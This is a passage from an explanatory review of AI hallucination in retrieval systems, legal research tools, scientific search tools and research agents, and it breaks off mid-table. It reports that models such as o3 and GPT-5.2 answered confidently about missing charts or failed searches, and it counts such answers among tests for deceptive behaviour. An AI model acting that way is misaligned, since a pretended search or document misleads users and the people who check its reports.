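Training the model worked better. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, pairing each with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage meant for another question. With Google's top result in the prompt, the trained model answered 45.7% of a set of ordinary search queries correctly. A larger Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and no such fine-tuning, scored at most 42.4%, even though it was ahead by more than 4 points when neither model used retrieval. Including bad passages in training helped mainly when the search failed completely. Compared with training only on top results, it added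 0.2 points with good passages and 3.2 with random ones.

Amiraz and colleagues trained language models on the most distracting passages they could find or generate. They used 800 questions with five passages each, and in half of the examples no passage contained the answer. The gain of up to 7.5% reported in their abstract comes from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of web questions. It answered 49.7% correctly after this training, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search results. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest gain over training on ordinary search results was 3.3 points, and on one of the four tests the method did slightly worse than training on reranked results.

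Most of the improvement came on questions where no passage held the answer. The smaller model's accuracy on such web questions rose from about 21% to 35%, which means it learned to ignore the passages and answer from memory. This is useful when the memory is right, but the training also rewarded the model for answers that nothing in the prompt supported. The researchers didn't report how often it declined to answer. Since fine-tuning on unknown facts can encourage invention, a developer who uses this method should also check whether the model invents more facts.

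### Whether random passages help

Cuconasu and colleagues found that passages resembling the question did harm, but completely unrelated ones sometimes helped. With only the answer passage in the prompt, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights got 56.4% of questions right. Adding one distracting passage before it lowered accuracy to 42.8%. One random passage in the same place lowered accuracy to 48.6%, but fourteen raised it to 58.6%.

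In a more realistic test, Llama 2 received four search results, whether or not they contained the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, which is the widely quoted relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts worked even better than Wikipedia passages, and strings of random words also helped.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and traced them largely to the test's instructions. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if no passage held the answer, and the software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. The prompt also lacked the formatting that chat models are designed to receive. Many wrong answers were therefore refusals or half-finished sentences. Such failures were often most common with no random passages in the prompt, so adding some seemed to help.

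Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, raised the token limit from five to 100, and removed the "NO-RES" option. Each pair of figures in this table gives accuracy with the answer passage alone, then with 14 random passages added.

| Model, 7 or 8 billion weights | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9%, 61.0% | 81.3%, 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6%, 67.9% | 87.0%, 85.1% |
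| Mistral | 75.9%, 72.4% | 85.7%, 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3%, 68.6% | 85.7%, 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6%, 52.3% | 87.1%, 86.8% |

With the original instructions and no random passages, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs contained placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in. Adding random passages had seemed to help Llama 3 a great deal with those instructions. With the revised instructions, random passages made almost no difference or did slight harm. The revised instructions raised Llama 2's accuracy by about 20 points when it was given only the answer passage.

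A third set of instructions asked for a short answer and let the model say it was unsure. When only the answer passage was present, every model scored 3 to 11 points lower with these instructions. The answer was always in the prompt in this test, so declining to answer could only lose points. The option to decline is more useful in real use, where the search often fails.

Yoran and colleagues had found that random passages lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average, which seems to conflict with both of these studies. But they replaced the useful passage with a random one, while these studies kept the useful passage and added random ones. A model seems able to ignore unrelated text when the answer is also there, but it may try to use that text when the answer is missing.

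### Too many passages

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them holds the answer, but also adds more distractors. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) varied the number of passages for four models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a strong search method, e5, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply. With the weaker BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only a little.

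This happened because e5's irrelevant passages were more misleading, even though e5 found the answers more often. With 40 passages, it found a relevant one for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25. To confirm the cause, Jin and colleagues gave models one passage with the answer and a growing number without it. Irrelevant passages from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with these more misleading ones. Tests that hide a fact in a long stretch of unrelated text can therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be with real search results.

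A passage's position in the prompt also affects accuracy. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests with 18 distracting passages, Llama 2 got 38% of questions right when the answer passage came last, just before the question, 23% when it came first, and 18% when it was in the middle. To reduce the harm from distracting passages, Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends and the lowest-ranked in the middle, where models make less use of them, so five passages would run 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This made almost no difference with a few passages but consistently helped with many.

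Fine-tuning models on questions together with their search results raised accuracy on question sets the models hadn't trained on, and accuracy fell less as the number of passages grew. Models improved further when trained to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering. A developer who can't retrain a model can still test different numbers of passages and use the number that gives the highest accuracy, which may be well below what the context can hold.

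### Passages that don't contain enough

Whether the retrieved passages together contain enough to answer the question matters more than whether a passage is relevant. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

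The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it while it is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements of sufficiency in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used these cases to compare how models answered:

| Model | Sufficient context: right, wrong, declined | Insufficient context: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1%, 14.3%, 1.6% | 9.6%, 40.4%, 50.0% |
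| GPT-4o | 82.5%, 12.7%, 4.8% | 23.1%, 15.4%, 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7%, 3.2%, 11.1% | 9.6%, 36.5%, 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4%, 25.4%, 3.2% | 9.6%, 34.6%, 55.8% |

Only 52 of the cases had insufficient context, so a difference of a few points between models means little. Newer models have also replaced all four. But wrong answers rose sharply for three of the four, and better search alone wouldn't remove the errors in the first column.

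Joren and colleagues also report that models declined to answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. A model should decline less when it has evidence, so the drop is a fault only to the extent that the new answers are wrong.

Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it was given no documents and 66.1% when it was given insufficient ones. They conclude that adding context leads to more hallucinations. But the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those for which the documents were insufficient, which may well be harder. Isolating the effect of the documents would require testing the same questions with and without them.

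Joren and colleagues found, however, that documents reduced errors overall for Mistral, a small open model, even though the documents often lacked enough information to answer the question. On one set of questions that require several facts, its wrong answers fell from 63.6% without documents to 59.4% with them. On another, they fell from 60.4% to 44.2%.

### Declining or searching again

If models declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient, they would also withhold many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' main tests, the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Often the model could answer without the context or fill in what was missing from it, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers.

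Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model turned these into a risk of error, and the system declined to answer if the risk was above a threshold that the developer could set. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers was up to 10 percentage points higher than with the model's confidence alone. The label added nothing for Gemma on the hardest set, where its overall accuracy was 18.4%.

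Training Mistral to decline backfired. The researchers changed a fifth of its training answers to "I don't know", either at random or only where the context was insufficient. On the harder set, the original model declined 11.8% of questions and got 59.4% wrong, while the trained versions declined about 2% or fewer and got about 75% wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had more success with the same idea, but they used "I don't know" for facts that the model didn't know. A label based only on the documents doesn't account for what the model could answer from memory.

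A system can also respond to a gap by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medication and the diet. A checking model detects that the results don't cover allergies, and the system searches again for words such as "rashes".

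Google tested its own product on 824 questions that require several steps, such as finding the two most watched television finales and comparing their lengths. The product answered 90.1% correctly when it had to choose among four collections, three of them unrelated to the question. Adding the unrelated collections hardly lowered its accuracy. The published figures don't separate the remaining 9.9% into wrong answers and refusals, so we can't calculate how often the product invented something.

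### When a passage contradicts the model

Some passages answer the question but conflict with what the model learned in training. The model should follow the passage if its own knowledge is out of date, as with last year's visa fee, but not if the passage comes from an unreliable website. A sufficiency check won't flag the unreliable passage, because Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficiency to require only a plausible answer, even if it is false.

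Models vary in whether they follow retrieved documents or what they learned in training. Llama 2 abandoned its correct answer about *General Hospital* because of a passage that didn't contradict it. But a smaller Llama 2 model rarely repeated the wrong names that the NQ-Swap test inserts into documents.

A controlled study by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, helps to explain the difference. They first recorded what models answered without documents, then gave them passages that supported another answer. Some were existing passages with one name swapped for another, as in NQ-Swap. A language model wrote the others to support the wrong answer. The models tended to resist the crude swaps but were highly receptive to the model-written passages, which were coherent. When given evidence for both answers, they tended to favour their original answer.

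If this holds for newer models, a well-written false page is much more dangerous than a garbled one, and text that another language model has confabulated is usually well written. Retrieving several independent sources offers some protection. Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as insufficient, so a system that checks for sufficiency could detect that two pages contradict each other, but not which one is right.

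### When no document arrives

Sometimes a file never reaches the model, for example because an upload failed. The model should then say so, but it may describe the file anyway. OpenAI tested this by deleting the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

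OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the test among its checks for deceptive behaviour. The word "deceptive" may suggest more intention than the test can establish, because a model that has learned to produce likely text can answer a question about the highest bar in a chart with a number even when there is no chart.

The 9% applies only to GPT-5, but OpenAI ran the card's deception tests again on GPT-5.4. Progress in one release doesn't always last into the next. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, guessed more than the release before it. Failures caused by missing files are easier to prevent than other retrieval failures, because ordinary software can check whether a file has arrived before the model sees the question.

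## Legal and scientific research tools

Many research assistants for lawyers and scientists pair a general model with a search of court rulings or journal articles, although sellers often call them domain-specific. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Westlaw's research assistant appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. If so, any advantage it has over GPT-4 alone comes from the search, document collection, instructions or checks that its owner, Thomson Reuters, has added, rather than from training a model on law.

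### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find rulings supporting their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. At least six of the rulings they cited didn't exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, as Damien Charlotin records in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

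A lawyer can catch an invented case fairly easily by looking up its name and finding nothing. A real case cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch because the name is right and the link works, so the lawyer has to read and understand the ruling. For example, Westlaw's assistant wrote that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court decided the opposite.

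When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real Virginia case decided by another judge. Checking that the case exists would not reveal the error. The researchers suspect that the search matched Wilgarten's name to the word "judge" and to the plaintiff, William Luther.

### Testing the legal products

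Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions that made the products fail. Eighty were general questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without search.

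An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is broader than confabulation, since it includes outdated law and misread rulings. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. People with legal training graded the answers by hand. When another grader independently marked 48 of them, the grades agreed 85% of the time (kappa 0.77), so these judgements are far more consistent than the ones behind SciFactCheck.

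| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

(The last column leaves out the incomplete answers and follows from the other figures.)

GPT-4 hallucinated on more questions than any of the three products. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so part of their advantage came from answering less often. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess more. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the products' search helped.

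The gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be chance, but answer length may explain some of it. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. The rates also do not apply to everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions.

The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often work out what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations but 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis's and 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis more than Westlaw.

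Some of these errors involved material from the wrong area of law. When asked about a deadline in bankruptcy law, Lexis+ AI described a tax court deadline. When asked whether an airline could get a lawsuit over a plane crash dismissed, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved passages about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. Even a collection that contains only law covers many subjects, and documents on different subjects share much of their vocabulary.

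A safeguard in Westlaw's assistant may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, but its assistant sometimes stated a rule from such a case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues think the software may add citations after the model has written the text and leave out the flagged ones. The lawyer then sees the rule without the flagged citation that would have shown it was outdated.

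### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Whether the test refutes these claims depends partly on what they meant. The LexisNexis claim could be true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. When the company released a second version of its assistant, it said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another used it for any plausible answer that is completely false.

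The narrow meaning is of little use to a lawyer. As Magesh and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations in that sense.

Another problem was that the first version of the study covered only Thomson Reuters's more limited product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's own practice guides and not court rulings. The company had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. It provided access after that version came out, and the researchers tested AI-Assisted Research on the same questions. They also rechecked every answer they had already graded, and the results for the other products were nearly identical. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers far more often than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

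A vendor could still object that lawyers ask easier questions than those in the study. Magesh and colleagues accept that their set may not be typical, but reply that they were testing the advertised claim that retrieval had solved the problem. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025, but all the answers date from spring 2024, and both the products and the models have changed since.

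### Legal products and ChatGPT

By 2025, ChatGPT could search the web, so it could be compared with legal products that also had search. For *VLAIR* (2025), the testing company Vals AI gave about 200 questions from American law firms to ChatGPT and three legal products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

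The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy. ChatGPT was more accurate on five of the ten types of question and tied on a sixth. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher on the quality of their sources. The one exception was questions that needed the latest information, where ChatGPT had better sources. On the overall score, which combines accuracy, sources and presentation, all four products scored within 4 points of each other and higher than the lawyers.

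These scores can't be converted into rates of invented facts, because answers could also lose points for being incomplete and the evaluators gave partial credit. On some questions, ChatGPT said that it couldn't find a particular ruling or law and then answered from its parametric knowledge. This approach sometimes earned points and was open about the missing source, but it still gave the user a closed-book answer.

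The choice of products also limits the comparison. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the published results. Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published results may overstate how well legal products perform as a group. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

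### Invented material in court filings

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had found 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by November 23, 2026. His database includes cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and occasionally cases in which AI use was only alleged. It separates invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases, and lists ten invented cases and seven misdescribed ones for the Avianca filing.

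The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter with more than five weeks to go. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, though he may still find more. He mainly credits better models and tools. People may also have become more careful as courts cracked down on such filings. He thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

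The database can't show how often legal research products fail. Most of the people who filed hallucinated material had used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The database also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, and it doesn't record how many filings were sound.

Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate directly in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid case citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that people also make many citation errors. If filings already contained many wrong page numbers and misspelled names, a few thousand invented cases would be hard to see among them. Their finding is therefore compatible with Charlotin's count and suggests that invented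 cases are still a small share of all faulty citations.

### How OpenScholar searches and checks its draft

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, which its developers split into 250-word passages. Each passage includes its paper's title, which helps when the passage doesn't name its subject.

For each question, the system takes the 100 closest passages from this collection. It also looks up keywords in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and searches academic websites. A reranker then scores all the passages for relevance to the question. The system keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives some extra weight to often-cited papers.

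The model writes a draft with citations and then up to three comments on it, such as a note that results on some topic are missing. If addressing a comment requires more evidence, the system searches again before the model revises the draft. Finally, the model checks whether the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a source and adds missing citations. Because the same model writes and checks the text, it may repeat its own misreadings. Adding a citation to a finished sentence also risks attaching a real paper that doesn't quite support it.

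This system has some domain training, much of it in the search. The developers trained the encoder further on scientific papers and fine-tuned the reranker for scientific questions. They also fine-tuned the small Llama model that writes the answers, and separately tried the system with GPT-4o, a general model.

The *OpenScholar* preprint reports that GPT-4o without search invented citations 78% to 90% of the time when asked for recent literature. It also reports that the OpenScholar system's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Adding the system's search and self-checking to GPT-4o raised the correctness of its answers by 12%. Since GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the search and self-checking help. The training of OpenScholar's small model seems to contribute little to its references by itself, since the model did worse than plain Llama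 3.1 in SciFactCheck, where the search was probably off.

The rate for general models wasn't always 78% to 90%, even in that period. When asked for the papers behind 11 medical reviews, GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references and Google's Bard invented 91.4%, according to *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024). The rate depends heavily on the topic and the wording of the request.

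Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with 108 answers written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's small model 51% of the time and those from OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without search 31% or 32% of the time. The general model with specialist search therefore did better than the small model trained for the task, but GPT-4o is probably also much larger.

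These preferences don't measure accuracy. OpenScholar's answers averaged 1,447 words with one model and 706 with the other, while the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The paper, which *Nature* accepted in 2026, attributes the advantage mainly to breadth and depth.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, scored errors in a reference's details separately from its relevance to the question. They gave ten medical prompts to several chatbots, including ChatGPT 3.5 and two research assistants, Elicit and SciSpace, and asked for ten references each time. The figures are the number of references with each fault, out of 100:

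| Fault | ChatGPT 3.5 | Elicit | SciSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented title | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or missing authors | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or missing date | 88 | 40 | 0 |
| Not relevant to the prompt | 77 | 58 | 60 |

Elicit and SciSpace got every title right, but more than half of their references failed the relevance test. Neither tool differed significantly from ChatGPT on relevance. Searching a collection of papers seems to have eliminated invented titles but done little to keep the results on topic.

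The relevance test was crude, though, because a paper failed if the prompt's keywords didn't appear in its title, abstract or own keywords. A useful paper about "elderly" patients could fail when the prompt said "older adults", and a useless one could pass because it mentioned the right disease. Irrelevance also added only 1 point to an overall error score with a maximum of 11, while a wrong title added 2. Both research assistants therefore had an excellent median score of 1, even though most of their references had failed on relevance.

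### What the specialist collection adds

Results for ChatGPT 3.5 are a poor guide to how general chatbots perform now. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), a test on four topics in cardiology, ChatGPT-5 found more of the papers that experts considered important than any other tool, and a higher share of its results were relevant. No tool invented a reference when asked for ten or fewer. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of the total, all after the eleventh place in a list. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic. The model apparently kept adding references after it had run out of papers it could find.

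Another 2026 study, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, is less favourable to general chatbots. Every chat tool tested invented references except OpenEvidence, a product for doctors. The researchers suggest that OpenEvidence may take its references from existing search features instead of letting a language model write them. If that explains the difference, a general chatbot could do the same by printing only the titles and links that its web search returned.

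A specialist collection can still offer editors' work and documents that aren't on the open web. LexisNexis (2025) advertises its editorial expertise and its tagging of documents by subject. Editors' notes could help most with misdescribed cases, for example by warning that a later ruling has overturned a case. But the notes help only if the model uses them when it writes the answer. Westlaw had red flags for overruled cases in 2024, and its assistant still repeated rules from some of them.

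The 6-point lead on sources in the Vals AI report is the clearest measured benefit, but it may not come from the collections alone, because the products also differ in their models and instructions. OpenScholar did 10% better than Perplexity Pro, a general search product, but that comparison has the same problem. The GPT-4o comparison kept the model the same but compared a specialist search with no search. To isolate the collection's effect, researchers would have to give one model the same questions twice, once with the specialist collection and once with the open web.

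## How much of the problem is specific to retrieval

When a chatbot that searches the web gives a wrong answer, the search may not be the cause. Such faults could be specific to retrieval in three senses. They might occur only when a system retrieves documents. They might occur anyway but be more frequent with retrieval. Or retrieval might change their form, for example from an invented court ruling to a real one that doesn't support the claim.

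One clear case without retrieval is enough to disprove the claim that models invent facts or drift off topic only when they use retrieval. Showing that retrieval changes how often this happens requires testing the same model on the same questions, with and without documents. Showing that retrieval changes the form of the errors requires tracing individual errors to their source.

How the documents reach the model also matters. In closed-book answering, the model receives no documents. A user can supply a correct document, such as a contract to summarise. A program can retrieve passages automatically, usually once per question. The model can also work as an agent that searches, reads pages and uses what it finds to choose the next search, sometimes dozens of times.

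### Both faults occur without retrieval

Models confabulate in closed-book tests such as AA-Omniscience, which don't involve search. Off-topic material doesn't need retrieval either. GPT-4o gave the man who likes yellow a job as a school bus driver without reading any documents, and ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from training. Stored memories can also bring in unrelated subjects, although selecting memories by their closeness to the question is itself a small form of retrieval.

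Faithfulness errors are specific to retrieval, because a model can't contradict a document it never received. Faithfulness scores therefore can't be used to compare closed-book answers with retrieval-based ones. Only factuality, or plain accuracy, can be measured in both.

### The same model with and without passages

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models 1,500 questions from three public datasets. Each model answered from its own knowledge and then with 5 to 100 passages from Wikipedia. The researchers retrieved the passages with two search methods and put them in three different orders. They gave the models whatever the search returned, whereas some other studies plant misleading text.

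Their main measure is the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it:

NDR = (1/Z) × Σ 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)]

Here f is the correctness of the answer to question q, k is the number of passages, o is their order, and f(q, 0) is the correctness without passages. The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and Z is the number of cases.

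Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly by itself. With retrieved passages, it answers 20 more correctly but gets 10 of the original 60 wrong. Its accuracy rises to 70%, but its no-degradation rate is 90% because retrieval made 10 of the 100 answers worse.

For all 11 models, retrieval made the answer worse in fewer than a fifth of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini did best, with robustness scores above 90%. Retrieval made Mistral-Large's answers worse on about 14% of the questions. It also lowered the model's overall accuracy, so it must have harmed more answers than it improved. o3-mini was less accurate than Mistral-Large without retrieved passages but more accurate with them.

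The 14% understates how much retrieval can harm a model that already answers most questions correctly, because retrieval can only spoil answers that would have been right without it. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly on its own and retrieval spoils 14 of those answers, it loses a fifth of its correct answers. This is also why some larger models had lower rates than smaller ones, since they answered more questions correctly on their own and retrieval had more correct answers to spoil.

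Another language model marked the answers. It agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of a sample, so some of the apparent losses are probably marking errors. The marks also don't distinguish invented facts from errors copied from Wikipedia.

Cao and colleagues tried to stop retrieval from spoiling answers that models could already get right. They had each model write a draft from memory, then put it in the prompt beside the passages. Retrieval spoiled fewer answers, but the draft seemed to limit the highest accuracy a model could reach, perhaps because models also kept wrong drafts. Asking a model to pick out the relevant passages first didn't help. Cao and colleagues suspect that real search results are harder to sort than the artificial noise on which that method had worked.

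All 11 models are now old. Today's leading models know far more, so there are more questions they would answer correctly without retrieval but could get wrong with it. However, they may also be better at rejecting a bad passage.

### Web access on and off

A developer can run the same chatbot with its browsing tool on or off. With browsing on, the model usually decides whether to search and how often, so this is closer to an agent than to a single automatic search. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-5's reasoning version in two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

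| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing removed about a third of the errors on concepts and nearly three quarters of those in biographies. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the details of one person's life appear in few documents, while a well-known concept appears in thousands. But people and concepts with their own encyclopedia articles are easy to look up, and browsing may help less with questions that no single page answers.

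Error rates were higher on prompts like those of ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5's reasoning version made a major factual error in 4.8% of its answers with browsing on, and 4.5% of its individual claims were wrong. Its answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, so it made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers, and most of these must have been minor. The older o3 made a major error in 22.0% of its answers. Both models could browse, so having a search tool can't explain the difference, though GPT-5 may have used it better.

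Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the model's reasoning version, falling to 5.8% with web access. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the rate with browsing below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news. Both can be right if Samaa TV's figures are the share of answers that contain an error and OpenAI's are the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the rate per claim is far lower because most answers contain many claims. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about one in ten answers with ten claims would contain an error.

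In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model that answers without long reasoning. According to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*, that was the reduction on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the model used the web. Without the web, the reduction was 19.7%. OpenAI gave only these relative changes, which don't show how much browsing itself helped. If both tests used the same questions, the ratio of errors with the web to errors without it fell by about 9%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* says the model uses its own knowledge to put recent news in context "rather than simply summarizing search results". Earlier versions apparently relied too heavily on search results.

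The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) no longer gives separate results for browsing on and off. It covers conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the set is unusually prone to errors and doesn't give the rate in normal use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the card doesn't always explain its tests properly, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

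These are a company's tests of its own models, marked largely by other models, but in all of them searching reduced false statements on average. Retrieval therefore doesn't generally make confabulation more frequent, though that was true of Mistral-Large's wrong answers in the Wikipedia test and may be true when the passages don't contain enough to answer the question.

A search tool creates one new way to mislead users, because the model can answer as though a failed search had worked. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that required browsing and making every call to the browsing tool return an error. The reasoning versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 gave deceptive answers 9.1% and 9.4% of the time, respectively. In a similar test for the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as Astra did. A model without search could invent the same fact, but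 the user wouldn't think it had come from the web.

### When the right document is in the prompt

When researchers give a model a correct document, any errors in its answer come from how it reads the text and writes about it, not from the search. All four models that Joren and colleagues compared made such errors.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with long answers. The model receives a document and a request, and its answer must fulfill the request and be accurate to the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines an updated version of this test with a closed-book test, a test in which models use a search tool, and a test about images, so it covers most of the relevant conditions with the same models. But each part has its own task and questions, so subtracting a model's closed-book score from its search score wouldn't give the effect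 of searching.

Supplied documents also change what counts as an error. Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give. The lease specifies one month, and the model adds from memory that the law requires two. A faithfulness test would mark the addition as unsupported whether or not it is true. A true addition might be the most useful sentence in the answer, while a false one would be a confabulation even though the model had the right document.

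This condition also requires the document to reach the model. OpenAI repeated its test with missing chart images on GPT-5.2, and the reasoning version answered anyway in 88.8% of cases when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". With more lenient requirements, it did so in 54% of cases. GPT-5.1 did so in about 34% of cases under either set of requirements. OpenAI partly attributes this to a conflict between following the instructions and declining to answer, since a model allowed to write only a number can't explain that the chart is missing.

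### Agents that search repeatedly

Research agents turn a request into a plan, search many times and write a long report with citations. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the whole process of six such agents, not only the final report. Software split the agents' visible work into single claims and planned steps. It then compared each claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each earlier claim with everything the agent had retrieved.

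If a cited document didn't support a claim, the software searched the agent's other documents. It classified the claim as misattributed if one of them supported it and as fabricated if none did.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Steps that strayed from the request | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
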